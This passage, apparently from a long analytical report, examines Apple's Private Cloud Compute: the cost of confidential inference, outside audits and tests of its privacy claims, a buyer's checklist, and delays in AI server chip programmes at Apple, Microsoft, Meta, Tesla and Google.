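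The scale still helps show what a service lacks. Google's Private AI Compute has a relay and anonymous tokens, which belong to Level 2, but in November 2025 outsiders could not check its attestations, so it did not fully meet that level. Microsoft's design lets clients check much more, but makes the relay optional. An ordinary confidential virtual machine might reach Level 1, depending on what its owner runs inside it.

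InfoQ quotes a Reddit user's simpler scale, which divides services into those that keep data, those that keep none and those whose operators cannot see the data. A confidential virtual machine and PCC could both be placed in the third category. Apple's scale distinguishes them because it also covers whether an attacker could pick out one person and whether users can check the claims.

A buyer may not need the protections in the order Apple lists them. The company with 200 servers for law firms already knows who its customers are, so hiding a firm's identity may matter less than protecting documents from the cloud operator. The company could reasonably work on some Level 3 protections before finishing Level 2. The scale also leaves out price, reliability and the laws that apply to the operator.

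### What confidential inference costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured a performance loss of 4.4 to 7.5 per cent on one H100 GPU rented from Microsoft's cloud. They ran Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights that is much smaller than Apple's, with the protection on and off. The loss was largest with small batches and short prompts, and shrank as both grew. Most of the loss came from encrypting transfers between the CPU and GPU and from starting each calculation. These delays stay roughly constant, so they matter less when the GPU has more work to do each time.

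They also ran the 7, 13 and 70 billion-weight versions of Llama 2 on Intel servers without a GPU. The main tests used prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128.

| Hardware | Slowdown | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% | Memory encryption and leaving the protected area |
| Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% | Memory encryption and virtualisation |
| Intel TDX, two processors | 12–24% | Encrypted traffic between processors; poor placement of data in memory |
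| Intel SGX, two processors | Up to 230% | Very poor placement of data in memory |
| One NVIDIA H100 | 4.4–7.5% | Encrypted transfers and starting calculations |

Running in any virtual machine, protected or not, added 1.8 to 5.4 per cent overhead. Cloud customers usually have that overhead already, so switching on TDX adds less for them than the figures in the table. The figures also depend heavily on settings. One Intel option that normally speeds up AI work raised the overhead from about 5 to 42 per cent. Intel provided hardware and some of the funding for the research, which is relevant when comparing its processors with NVIDIA's.

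The extra cost in servers is slightly larger than the slowdown. If protection reduces throughput by a fraction h, a company needs

1 / (1 − h) − 1

more machines for the same work. At 7.5 per cent, a service that needed 1,000 GPUs would need another 81. At $35,000 each, they would cost about $2.8 million. At 24 per cent, it would need 316 more.

In the same tests, generating text with the seven-billion-weight model cost up to twice as much on a protected H100 GPU as on a protected CPU when few requests were processed together. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also improved the GPU's relative cost. A small service with light traffic could therefore start on CPUs.

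None of these results applies directly to a model that needs several GPUs. The H100 doesn't protect its direct links to other GPUs, so protected H100s have to exchange data through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 gigabytes per second between separate protected machines, compared with 40 between unprotected ones. A model with 1.2 trillion weights would run very slowly under those conditions.

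Blackwell should reduce this problem because it encrypts the links between GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues say it also encrypts the GPU's memory, and they expected the additional encryption to slow it noticeably compared with the H100. They could not test this because no cloud company yet rented out the B100, an early Blackwell chip, with the protection switched on.

Google has since begun to offer confidential Blackwell machines. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026), who lead Google's confidential computing products, describe the effect on performance as "minimal" but give no figure. Google's machines pair a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, with AMD processors, whereas PCC uses Intel's. A company planning a large service should rent the exact configuration for a few days and measure its performance with several GPUs working together.

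### What another customer can rent

Google made several related products available around the same time. The Blackwell machines were in preview in June. Google also released open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device and decrypts it only inside an attested server. Customers of Confidential Space, Google's service for processing sensitive data, can have Intel check the attestation before a server receives any keys, so they don't have to rely on Google to vouch for its own machines.

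The company serving law firms could use Confidential Space with H100s, which is generally available, and Intel's verification service. This would give it isolation, encrypted prompts and an independent check of each server. It would not get Apple's ledger or the right to approve the host software. According to InfoQ, no other cloud customer tracks a provider's hardware as closely as Apple does. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla promise that the work for Apple will benefit all Google Cloud customers. If Google offered every customer the open-source host software with attestation, a small company would get one of the hardest parts of Apple's design without having to negotiate for it.

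### Physical attacks on isolation hardware

Intel and AMD processors encrypt a protected virtual machine's data before writing it to memory. In 2025 several university teams published attacks on this encryption that require physical access to a server. Some recovered protected data, and some recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. Intel and AMD do not promise that their technologies will prevent this kind of physical attack.

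Some marketing claims are stronger than these results support. NVIDIA says that with its technology "no one, not even the system's builders," can look at users' data. But its GPUs depend on a protected CPU to start them and send them work, so an attack on the CPU can weaken the security of the whole server.

An attacker with a stolen signing key could try to pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine PCC node. Apple's ledger should prevent this because the computer would not be listed in it. The second root of trust should also prevent it because one vendor's key would not be enough.

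An attacker who works at the data centre and tampers with a genuine, listed server is harder to stop, because the statements from both vendors could still be correct. Guards, cameras and locked cabinets make the attempt riskier, and frequent recycling of the software limits how much old data the attacker can find. Target diffusion, which spreads requests over the fleet without regard to who sent them, prevents the attacker from waiting at one machine for a chosen person's email. But the attacker could still read any requests that reached that server.

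The memory of a GPU or an Apple processor is inside the chip package, where it is difficult to reach, but server CPUs usually use separate memory modules that technicians can remove. Apple therefore gave up some physical protection when it added Intel's processors, and has to make up for it with the ledger and the data centre's security.

*A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that such attacks do not refute Apple's approach, because they show that there is now a boundary "worth attacking, measuring," and improving. That is a fair defence of the method, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to decide this year whether to send medical records to a rented server and needs to know how hard it would be for the owner to tamper with that server.

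### Whether approval can replace ownership

The main argument for the move is that Apple still controls which software can handle requests. A node can belong to Google and contain Intel's and NVIDIA's chips, but it receives no requests unless it runs software that Apple has approved. Converge Digest concludes that the extension "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud". Unmitigated Risk makes a related point about PCC in general, that the user's device determines whether a server is acceptable instead of relying on the operator's word.

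This argument works well for software, because phones would reject a node that Google had altered. Leaving its own data centres also helped Apple, because in Google Cloud other companies' chips supply part of the evidence about what software a node is running. On Apple silicon, a user relies on Apple's hardware to report accurately on Apple's software.

The argument is weaker for hardware. Apple can refuse to approve a new Intel chip, but it cannot inspect every circuit, and approving a chip does not fix its flaws. Whether more vendors make users safer depends on how the design combines them. If four vendors each had a 1 per cent chance per year of a flaw that could expose data by itself, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 3.9 per cent. If an attacker needed flaws from two vendors at once, the chance would be far smaller. In Apple's design, forging an attestation requires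 defeating two vendors, but a serious flaw in one vendor's isolation might be enough to read the data.

Sandhu asks what would happen if a government ordered Google to do something that Apple would fight in court. An order to hand over stored requests should produce nothing useful, because Google would have only encrypted traffic. If Google obeyed an order to change the software, phones would stop using the changed nodes. An order to tamper physically with a running server is more worrying, because Google owns the server and Apple might not find out. The tampering could not easily target one user, but it could collect requests from many people unconnected to the investigation.

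9to5Mac found that Apple asks users for permission before some features, including a tool that generates shapes in its office apps, send data to Google Cloud. The first version of PCC used remote models without such notice. Users who trust Apple but not Google can decline and do without the feature.

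## Checking whether the privacy claims hold

An iPhone automatically checks that a PCC node runs software on Apple's public list. It cannot check whether that software does what Apple promises, so people outside the company have to check this. They have found a flaw in the node's software that earned a large reward, and several differences between Apple's documentation and the live service.

### The doubts in 2024

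Trail of Bits reviewed PCC in June 2024, the week Apple announced it, using only the announcement. The security firm thought the conventional security design was excellent but was less sure how much of it outsiders could check, because that depended on what Apple, which it called "notoriously secretive", chose to release. If Apple published only compiled programs, researchers would have to work out what the programs did from the machine code, which might be impossible for Apple's custom AI hardware.

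Trail of Bits also pointed out that Apple effectively owns the keys behind PCC's attestations. An attestation can protect users from an intruder who alters a server, but it is weaker evidence that Apple itself has not altered one. The statistical audit of the load balancer might fail too, because an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and some nodes could fake the figures unless the auditor measured traffic on the network.

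Apple's GPUs had also undergone less testing with AI than NVIDIA's. Earlier that year, Trail of Bits had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a GPU read data another program had left behind, including a language model's answers. It affected Apple's M2 chip but not NVIDIA's GPUs. To exploit it, an attacker would have to run a program on the same machine as the victim's request, and Trail of Bits thought PCC's non-targetability would make that harder.

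Four months later Apple opened its research tools to everyone and published some source code, which largely answered the first doubt. The doubt about the keys still applies to Apple's own servers, though in Google Cloud chips from other companies supply part of the evidence.

### Published software and the research environment

Researchers can download a PCC release, check its hash against the transparency log, and then run it in the Virtual Research Environment, which requires a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

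According to Apple, the ordinary programs in this environment run exactly as they do on a node. Apple adapted the start-up process and the core of the operating system to work in a virtual machine, and added a virtual Secure Enclave. A researcher could send the virtual node a request containing an unusual phrase, then search its memory and storage for that phrase after the reply. Finding it would be strong evidence against the promise of deletion, while a search that found nothing would be weaker evidence for it, because the test might not have triggered the fault.

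Apple's virtual research environment uses demonstration models instead of the ones that answer users, and it cannot reproduce the physical chip or the behaviour of thousands of servers working together. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple has promised to publish the software and provide research tools. It has also promised access to live nodes in a special research mode, which would let researchers test the real hardware.

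The published source code is easier to read than machine code, but it covers only part of the system. It includes the programs that create and check attestations, the software on the user's device that contacts PCC, the log filter and the research tools. Apple allows only limited use of the code, and the developer Saagar Jha, quoted by Tsai (2024), noted that the licence lasts 90 days and that the code is not open source.

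A researcher also cannot confirm that the source code produced the software on the nodes. With a **reproducible build**, anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file as the company, with the same hash. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC doesn't offer this. Apple also removes the names of functions and variables that would help a researcher follow the finished programs. To find out what a node does, a researcher therefore has to study the machine code, using the source as a guide that may be inaccurate.

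### What the bug bounty has found

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found the flaw that made it possible to redirect a node's logs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) says that he found it through the research environment and received $150,000. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) also reports the award. In 2024 this was the most Apple offered for exposing user data from a privileged position on the network. It offered up to $250,000 if the attacker didn't need such a position, and up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure through a configuration mistake. These amounts may have changed in October 2025, when Apple raised many of its rewards and doubled the top one, for attacks comparable to mercenary spyware, to $2 million.

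The flaw has a medium severity rating of 6.5 out of 10 in MITRE's record, which shows no sign that anybody had exploited it. The case is good evidence that the programme works, since an outsider used Apple's public tools to find a problem and Apple fixed it. But the flaw was in approved software, so until Apple replaced that software, an iPhone could check a flawed node correctly and still send it a request.

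It is harder to know what to conclude when nobody reports a flaw. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a release contains a serious flaw, and ten researchers each have a 5 per cent chance of finding it within a year. They would miss it 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the time. After a year without a report, the chance that the flaw exists would have fallen only to

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5) ≈ 37%

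In this invented example, the chance would still be 50 per cent if nobody looked, so the amount of research matters as much as the size of the reward.

### Tests from a user's device

Dittmar and colleagues studied how the live service responds to requests, which research on Apple's published software does not show. They examined Apple's software on a Mac and a research iPhone and sent requests to the service. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple documents, but found that the service did not enforce all of the protocol's rules.

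PCC's Token Granting Token (TGT) proves that a device is eligible, and each request also carries a One-Time Token (OTT). The table shows how the service handled tokens that it should have rejected.

| Token sent | What should happen | What the service did |
|---|---|---|
| An OTT that the device had already used | Rejection after one use | Accepted the same token two to five times |
| A TGT and an OTT from different Macs | The node checks that they belong together | Accepted them |
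| A TGT without a valid signature | The published code checks the signature | Accepted it if the OTT was valid |
| A completely blank TGT | Rejection | Rejected it |
| An expired OTT | Rejection | Rejected it |

The signature result is the most useful for judging the other kinds of evidence. PCC's live service apparently had its signature check switched off, which only a test could reveal. Anyone who read the published source would conclude that PCC checks the signature.

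These faults mostly affect Apple, since the tokens exist to limit use of the service. Dittmar and colleagues reported no way to read another person's requests, and a user without a valid OTT still could not get an answer. But if Apple later blocks abusive users by their TGTs, as it has said it might, it will need to check the signatures, or abusers could make up new TGTs.

Another finding affects users more directly. In the standard on which Apple based its tokens, each token contains a random number. Apple instead calculates that number from the TGT and an extra random value called a salt:

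OTT number = SHA-256(TGT ‖ salt)

Anyone who has all three values can confirm that an OTT came from a particular TGT, and so work out which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request. The design is meant to let the node check that the two tokens belong together, but the node did not make that check in the tests, so Apple was accepting a small privacy risk without getting the benefit.

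The researchers told Apple about these problems before submitting their paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks, according to the slides Dittmar and colleagues presented on 30 June 2026. The tests are older than the slides, so the live service may have changed since.

#### How good the model was

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues also measured the quality of PCC's answers. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for which Apple had published its own scores. Across all their tests, they made more than 40,000 requests.

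When the researchers showed the model five example questions with answers beforehand, as Apple did in 2024, it scored noticeably below Apple's figures. When they instead asked it to reason step by step, its score was between those Apple published in 2024 and 2025. They thought differences in set-up were the most likely explanation, but could not rule out that Apple had tested a different version of the model. The best model on a public leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was 16.7 to 22.8 per cent ahead of PCC.

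The researchers also compared the models' judgements. Apple's model disagreed with at least one of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 14 of 31 moral dilemmas, which the researchers took as a sign that Apple had trained its own model. When they gave Apple's model identical CVs under different names, it declined to choose between the candidates. When they forced it to choose, it always picked the first one, whatever the name.

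Apple has since replaced its models, so none of these results describes the current service. The token findings may have stayed accurate for longer, because Apple could replace its models without changing how it checks tokens.

### The scope of the auditors' reports

An accounting firm can inspect things that outside researchers never see, such as the procedure for admitting servers. Apple commissioned Ernst & Young (EY) to examine this part of PCC. EY's two reports cover 21 months without a gap. The first, dated 4 February 2026, covers 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025, and the second, dated 25 June 2026, covers 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026.

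In both reports, EY concluded that Apple had effective controls over its provisioning system, which checks new servers and gives them certificates. This supports Apple's claim that only genuine, properly checked machines receive certificates, which would be hard to verify any other way. According to Apple's description, one control is a check that the signing hardware has not issued any certificates outside the ceremonies.

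The reports do not give an opinion on the "performance or integrity" of Apple's AI services. They also exclude users' devices, the accuracy of answers and the security work done by Apple's landlords. Even an effective provisioning system could give a certificate to a genuine server whose approved software failed to delete emails.

Apple's reports cover three of the five categories in the standard EY used: security, processing integrity and confidentiality. They do not cover availability or privacy. Apple's description mentions protections such as changing the storage key at each restart, but this description is not an audit of how PCC handles each request. The published reports give EY's conclusion without listing the individual tests or their results. EY offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and says that flaws in a manufacturer's components and persistent, well-equipped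 attackers, among other things, could defeat Apple's controls.

Neither report covers the servers in Google Cloud, so a company comparing services should check which dates and type of hardware an audit covers before relying on it. It should also read the conditions, because EY intends the reports for Apple, members of Apple's research-device programme and Apple's business customers, and anyone else who reads them has to agree not to rely on them.

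NCC Group's review for Google examined more of the software that handles requests. Neither kind of report replaces the other, because a code review provides little evidence about who could have tampered with a server in transit.

### Proving what a program is and what it does

Attestation can identify the program a distant computer is running without showing how that program behaves. Haldar, Chandra and Franz described this problem in 2004, in a passage that Husain and Nguyen quote. Even if you know that the computer runs Outlook 5.1, you still have to trust Outlook's maker that the program follows a particular security policy.

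Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this in practice with two photograph-processing programs. They modelled the experiment on Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode that Apple (2026) introduced in September to prove that a photograph is genuine. The iPhone sends the raw picture to PCC, which checks its signatures and turns it into an ordinary image file. PCC needs access to the picture's contents to do this.

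Both programs passed the same checks and returned the same images, but the dishonest one also kept a **gradient**, the set of numbers used to adjust a model's weights during training. In this case, saving the gradient was as intrusive as saving a photograph.

In the simple model they used, each unit in the first layer multiplies the pixel values x by a set of weights and adds a number called the bias. If g is the gradient for the bias, the gradient for the weights is g multiplied by x. Dividing one by the other gives back the pixels:

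x = (g · x) / g

If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and g is 0.3, the program would save 0.06, 0.15, 0.27 and 0.3. Dividing the first three by the last recovers the original pixels. The size of the saved data also reveals that the program kept the picture. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colours and four bytes per value takes up 49,152 bytes, which is the 48 kilobytes that the program saved.

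The user would probably not have noticed, because the dishonest program took at most 2.1 milliseconds longer to reply in the main test. With larger photographs, calculating and saving the gradient added 3 to 57 milliseconds, usually less than 7 per cent of the total time. When the researchers removed the program from the approved list, the client rejected it, so the check itself was working.

The experiment only modelled PCC, so it is not evidence of what Apple does. The method recovers an exact picture only under narrow conditions, including a suitable first layer and a gradient from a single photograph. The dishonest program could write to a normal disk, whereas a dishonest release on one of Apple's nodes would have to get the data past the log filter before the next restart made it unreadable.

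#### Whether published software solves the problem

*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that experts can check whether PCC alters a photograph because "they can examine the software that does the work". The same argument also applies to secret copies of the photograph, because Apple would have to log and publish any software release that made them, as with every other release.

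This is a good answer to the claim that attestation is useless, and Selmanaj's discovery shows that outsiders do examine PCC's software closely. It is less convincing as a guarantee, because studying machine code takes time, on top of the delay of up to 90 days before Apple publishes a release. Husain and Nguyen add that reviewers have to examine settings, model weights and the tools a model can call. Weights are particularly hard to review, because a model can respond differently to certain inputs without any line of code specifying this.

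Reproducible builds would make reviewers' work easier, but reviewers would still have to read the code. A more practical approach is to limit what any approved program could do with a secret copy. Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the photograph software only temporary memory, and blocking storage and outgoing connections unless the software needs them and someone independent has checked them. Reviewers could then concentrate on the few ways data could leave instead of understanding every calculation. PCC already works partly like this, which makes the log filter one of the most important programs to examine.

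A company can also avoid the problem by having the device send less data. The iPhone could process the raw picture into an image on the device and send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it followed the approved steps without revealing the raw picture. Husain and Nguyen think this currently takes too much computation for complex image processing.

Some data leaves PCC by design. According to Apple's privacy notice for Reference Image, PCC sends Apple the camera sensor's identifier and some details about the photograph, and Apple may keep some information as business records. The notice does not say that Apple keeps the picture. Because a feature that runs on PCC can still send data to Apple, users should read the notice for each feature.

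### A checklist for judging a service

Buyers can use the table to assess any AI service that makes similar promises. They should ask for evidence that covers the current software and every type of server in use, since a report on last year's system may not apply to either.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What remains trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server keeps no user data | Software that outsiders can run and search for leftover data; a complete list of what can leave the server | Reviewers have examined the current release and found every exit |
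| Staff cannot read requests | Software without a shell, debugger or general log; an independent attempt to get round the limits | The hardware's isolation works, and nobody has tampered with the server |
| Only approved software receives requests | The user's device checks each server against a public log | The chip makers protect their signing keys |
| The source code matches the running software | Reproducible builds | Without them, the company's word |
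| Nobody can single out one user | An outside relay, blindly signed tokens and tests of the live service | The relay operator and the service do not share records |
| The servers are genuine | An audit of how the company checks and admits them | The auditor tested the right things, and the landlords did their part |
| The company does not train on requests | A written promise, plus technical limits on storage and outgoing data | No approved program has a hidden way round those limits |
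| The company fixes flaws | Dated public records of reports and repairs | Researchers are looking, and the company answers them |

The company with 200 servers for law firms could do better than Apple on the fourth row, because a system built mostly from open-source software is easier to make reproducible. It will attract far fewer volunteer researchers, so it will probably have to pay for a review. Before relying on the result, it could give the reviewers two versions of its software, one of which secretly keeps documents the way Husain and Nguyen's did. If the reviewers approve both, the company needs different reviewers or software that is easier to check.

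## Staffing and scheduling the work

Several teams spend years building an integrated stack, and a delay by one can hold up all the others. Apple's dedicated AI server chip is reportedly late, and Microsoft's Maia 200 reportedly reached production months later than planned. The companies rarely discuss such delays, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed employees.

### The teams and the order of their work

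| Team | Its work | What it needs first | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | Chooses the chip's memory, number formats and matrix sizes | A forecast of the models the chip will run | Every other team |
| Verification | Simulates the design to find mistakes before manufacture | Finished parts of the design | Manufacture |
| Packaging | Joins the chip to its memory and to other chips | The chip's size, power and connections | Finished chips |
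| Compilers | Turn models into instructions for the chip | The instruction set and a simulator | Useful performance |
| Kernel | Adapts the core of the operating system to the chip | A simulator, then real chips | Any software on the server |
| Security | Designs the root of trust, secure boot and attestation | The outline of the chip and a list of likely attackers | Manufacture, then every software release |
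| Fleet operations | Installs, admits and repairs servers | Test servers and approved metrics | Service to users |

The security team has an earlier deadline than the other software teams. On an Apple chip, the first program that runs at start-up is built into the silicon, so the team must finish it before the design goes to the factory. The kernel and compiler teams can keep correcting their work after the chips come back. The compiler team should still join early, because a matrix unit of the wrong width wastes part of the chip on every request.

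Suppose architecture takes 6 months, design and verification 15, manufacture 6, testing the first chips 4, and installing servers 5. The programme then takes 36 months. The compiler team can start in month 6 and has until month 27, when the first chips arrive. If its work takes 18 months, it can slip by three months without delaying anything. By contrast, each extra month of verification delays the launch by a month.

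A mistake that reaches the factory causes a longer delay. If engineers need three months to find and correct it, and the factory needs another six to make new chips, the launch slips by nine months. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, which sells verification software, Wilson Research Group found that only 14 per cent of chip projects produced a working design on the first attempt at manufacture. Many of those chips were much simpler than an AI accelerator. A schedule that leaves no time for a second attempt is therefore optimistic.

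#### Team sizes and costs

Companies seldom publish the size of their chip teams. Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's team, which was working with the chip company Broadcom, had doubled to 40 people. Industry sources cited in the article put the cost of one version of an ambitious chip at $500 million and said that software and supporting hardware could double that to $1 billion, the figure used in the break-even example. Sending a finished design to the factory, a step called **tape-out**, costs tens of millions of dollars each time.

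Published pay figures are a poor guide to what these engineers cost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of computer hardware engineers at about $155,000 in May 2024, but that figure excludes shares, which can be a large part of pay at the biggest technology companies.

A small company doesn't need the chip teams, but it can't shrink fleet operations in proportion to its fleet. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016) recommends at least eight engineers for a team at one site that has to answer alarms at any hour, so that two can be on call at a time and each is on duty one week in four. If each engineer costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the company with 200 servers for law firms would spend $2 million a year, or $10,000 per server. A company that needed ten times as many engineers for 20,000 servers would spend $1,000 per server.

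### Apple's Baltra

The Information first reported in December 2024 that Apple was developing its first server chip designed specially for AI, code-named Baltra, and expected to have it ready for mass production by 2026. The report cited three people with direct knowledge of the chip. One of them said Broadcom was working on the chip's networking technology, which lets many chips share the work of one model.

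Apple's chip group in Israel, which had designed the processors that replaced Intel's in the Mac, was reportedly in charge. According to TechRadar's *Apple set to build a server chip to service its own AI*, a summary of the same report, Apple had cancelled a powerful Mac chip that summer to free engineers in Israel for Baltra. That chip would have joined four smaller ones together.

Apple may have had another reason for dropping it. iClarified's *Apple Canceled M2 Extreme and M3 Extreme Chip Projects [Report]* (2026) attributes the cancellation of two high-end Mac chips to concerns about cost and demand. It isn't clear whether either was the four-part chip. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of engineers would sensibly take them from the product least likely to sell.

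#### The moving date

Early reports on Baltra's timing described different stages of the project, which made its expected date seem to slip. In May, Gurman (2025) wrote in *Apple is developing specialized chips for glasses, new Macs, and AI servers* that Apple planned to complete the project by 2027. Apple was still considering designs with two, four or eight times as many main processing and graphics cores as its M3 Ultra. In December 2025, TrendForce's *Apple Reportedly Pushes In-House AI Chip, Eyes 2027 Server Deployment* relayed an estimate that design work would take about another year.

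Sohail, writing for the technology site Wccftech, reported that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected mass production in the second half of 2026. Saleem, at the same site, gave 2027 or 2028 for mass deployment. Both dates could be right, because a company might start production late in one year and fill its data centres over the next two. The reports also differ on the manufacturing process. The Information named TSMC's N3P, while TrendForce and TechNode named the older N3E.

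The first clear report of a delay came on 15 July 2026, when Reuters' *Apple chasing AI chip company deals, The Information reports* said that Apple had planned to ship Baltra that year but had pushed it back. Reuters could not verify this, and Apple did not immediately comment. The article gave no cause or new date.

One possible cause is that Apple's needs changed. According to the same article, Apple tried earlier in 2026 to run Google's Gemini models on its own servers and found that the Mac-based chips could not handle them. If Apple specified Baltra in 2024 for its own smaller models, the Gemini models might have required a different design. No published account says this happened.

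According to 龙, in the Chinese business-news article *自研芯片难堪重任，苹果转向收购突围AI服务器困局*, Apple has had wider difficulty with servers because its designers have long concentrated on saving energy in mobile devices, whereas an AI server needs high power, fast memory and the capacity to handle many requests at once. This may explain why the M2 Ultra struggled, but it explains a late Baltra less well, because that chip was supposed to be designed for servers from the start.

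#### Where the project stands

In the meantime, Apple is reportedly upgrading its servers to the M5 Ultra. In August, *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers* (Charlton, 2026) described photographs captioned "Apple M5 Server", which would fit that plan if they are genuine. The more competitive M7 Ultra would follow, but 龙 reports that its server version won't be ready until 2029.

*Apple's rumored M7 Ultra targets 1.5TB of memory and Blackwell-class AI performance* (James, 2026) adds that the largest memory option depends on the memory shortage easing. A single chip with 1.5 terabytes could hold all 1.2 trillion weights reported for the new Siri's model, at one byte each. It is unclear whether Baltra is still a separate chip or Apple has made it part of this line.

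Apple may also want to sell servers. TechSpot's *Apple could return to the server market with M8 Ultra hardware* (2026) describes a possible machine with two or four M8 Ultra chips. It would not appear before 2029, and Apple could still cancel it. To sell it, Apple would need staff it has had little need for since it stopped selling servers in 2011, including support staff for businesses and more engineers for MLX, its software framework for AI developers.

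| Subject | Confirmed by Apple | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI server chip | Nothing; Apple declined to comment in 2025 | Baltra exists and is late |
| Broadcom | A deal of over $30 billion for custom chips and wireless parts | Broadcom supplies Baltra's networking technology |
| Cancelled Mac chip | Nothing | Apple dropped it to free engineers, or because of cost and demand |
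| Current PCC servers | Apple silicon, plus NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud | M2 Ultra chips, with M5 Ultra ones to follow |

The Broadcom deal is the closest thing to official evidence, but it is weak. Apple (2026) announced in July that Broadcom would design and produce "custom silicon components" and wireless technology for a wide range of products. Broadcom told the US securities regulator that it would develop and supply custom chips for several generations of Apple products through 2031. Neither company mentioned servers. Morningstar's *Apple*, an investment note, describes the custom chips as "likely for artificial intelligence", but this is an analyst's inference. SiliconANGLE's *Apple promises to buy $30B worth of US-made chips from Broadcom* (2026) mentions the 2024 reports of a joint AI chip but says the new custom chips are for Apple's devices.

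### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 and planned to begin mass production of the next one, code-named Braga, in 2025. In June 2025 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that production had been delayed by at least six months, into 2026, because of unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover.

The Information gave more detail about two of these causes. OpenAI, then expected to be a major user of the chip, had asked for new features, and the revised design became unstable in simulation. Some teams had also lost a fifth of their members. Late changes and departures make each other worse, because the engineers who leave often know which parts of the design a new feature will affect.

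Microsoft announced the finished chip as Maia 200 in January 2026, with a first site already running, although in August ServeTheHome still described the company as preparing to install it. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed the original date, the turnover or OpenAI's requests, so any study of the delay has to rely on anonymous accounts.

Microsoft reportedly responded with simpler designs through 2028, including an interim chip made by linking two existing ones, according to The Information in July 2025. Maia 300 followed nine months after Maia 200, with large-scale installation due from 2027. That would be a quick recovery, but Microsoft may not meet the installation schedule.

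### Programmes that stopped and restarted

Meta built an inference chip, tested it on a small scale and abandoned it in 2022. According to Reuters, the chip performed badly in the test, and Meta ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs instead. But Meta kept designing chips, and by 2024 it was using a later one to choose which posts and advertisements people see. This second attempt had a well-defined job because Meta's recommendation systems had a large and steady demand for inference. In March 2025, Reuters reported that Meta was testing its first chip for training.

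Tesla designed a chip and a supercomputer called Dojo to train its driving software. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was disbanding the team and that its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed the closure and called the second version of Dojo "an evolutionary dead end". He did not want to divide Tesla's engineers between Dojo and the very different chips they were designing for its cars and robots. In January 2026, with the next car chip nearly finished, Musk said that Tesla would restart work on a third version of Dojo.

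Restarting chip development is harder than the length of the pause suggests, because the company has to rebuild its team while rivals employ some of the people who know the old design. Chips made for an earlier generation of models may also offer little to build on.

Google has kept its TPU programme going for more than a decade. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google designed, verified, built and installed the first TPU in only 15 months. It did so by keeping the chip simple. The TPU only ran models, so Google could keep training them on other hardware. It plugged into existing servers like an extra card, so Google didn't have to design a new server. The host computer sent the TPU each instruction, so the chip didn't need circuits to fetch its own, and engineers could find faults more easily.

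Google's own services could use its TPU as soon as it worked, and each generation gave the compiler team real traffic to learn from. Google also has agreements for Broadcom to develop and supply TPUs through 2031, according to Boardroom Alpha, which summarises company filings. Google's dates are still not dependable despite its long experience, since customers were still waiting for the eighth generation in November.

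The programmes' first products are a more useful comparison than their ages. Google began with a small chip for work it already had, while Dojo was meant to replace a whole training system, and Apple was reportedly considering a chip with up to eight times as many cores as its largest. Age alone does not explain the difference, because a programme that fails early is also young when it ends.

### Departures and hiring

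Chip engineers move often between the large companies and start-ups, but good evidence that a particular move delayed a chip is scarce.

| Movement | What happened | Link to a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, by June 2025 | Some Maia teams reportedly lost a fifth of their staff | Direct, but from anonymous sources |
| Tesla to DensityAI, 2025 | About 20 Dojo staff reportedly joined a start-up founded by former colleagues | Departures came shortly before Dojo closed; cause unclear |
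| Google to OpenAI, 2023 | Richard Ho, who had helped lead the TPU programme and later worked at the start-up Lightmatter, went on to run OpenAI's chip team | None reported at Google |
| Apple to OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI reportedly hired dozens of hardware staff, many of them from Apple, for its planned devices | None reported for Baltra |
| Groq to NVIDIA, December 2025 | NVIDIA licensed the chip start-up's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross | None reported |

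It is unclear from the published accounts whether engineers left Tesla because they expected the project to close, or whether the project closed partly because they left. Google's case is clearer, since the TPU programme continued after Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, left in 2016 to found Groq. A company can survive the loss of a founder if several people understand each part of the chip.

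Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Johny Srouji, who ran Apple's chip group, had considered leaving. Srouji then told staff that he did not plan to leave any time soon, and in April 2026 Apple made him Chief Hardware Officer, according to its *Company News*. Apple may have promoted him to keep him, but nobody has linked the episode to Baltra.

Which teams people leave matters more than how many people leave. If a verification team of 50 loses ten people, the company immediately loses 20 per cent of its testing capacity. If each replacement takes four months to hire and another six to become fully productive, the team loses at least 40 person-months before the new hires start, and more while experienced engineers train them. These figures are illustrative, but the schedule above has no slack for verification, so departures there would delay the launch sooner than departures from other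 teams.

### What a year's delay costs

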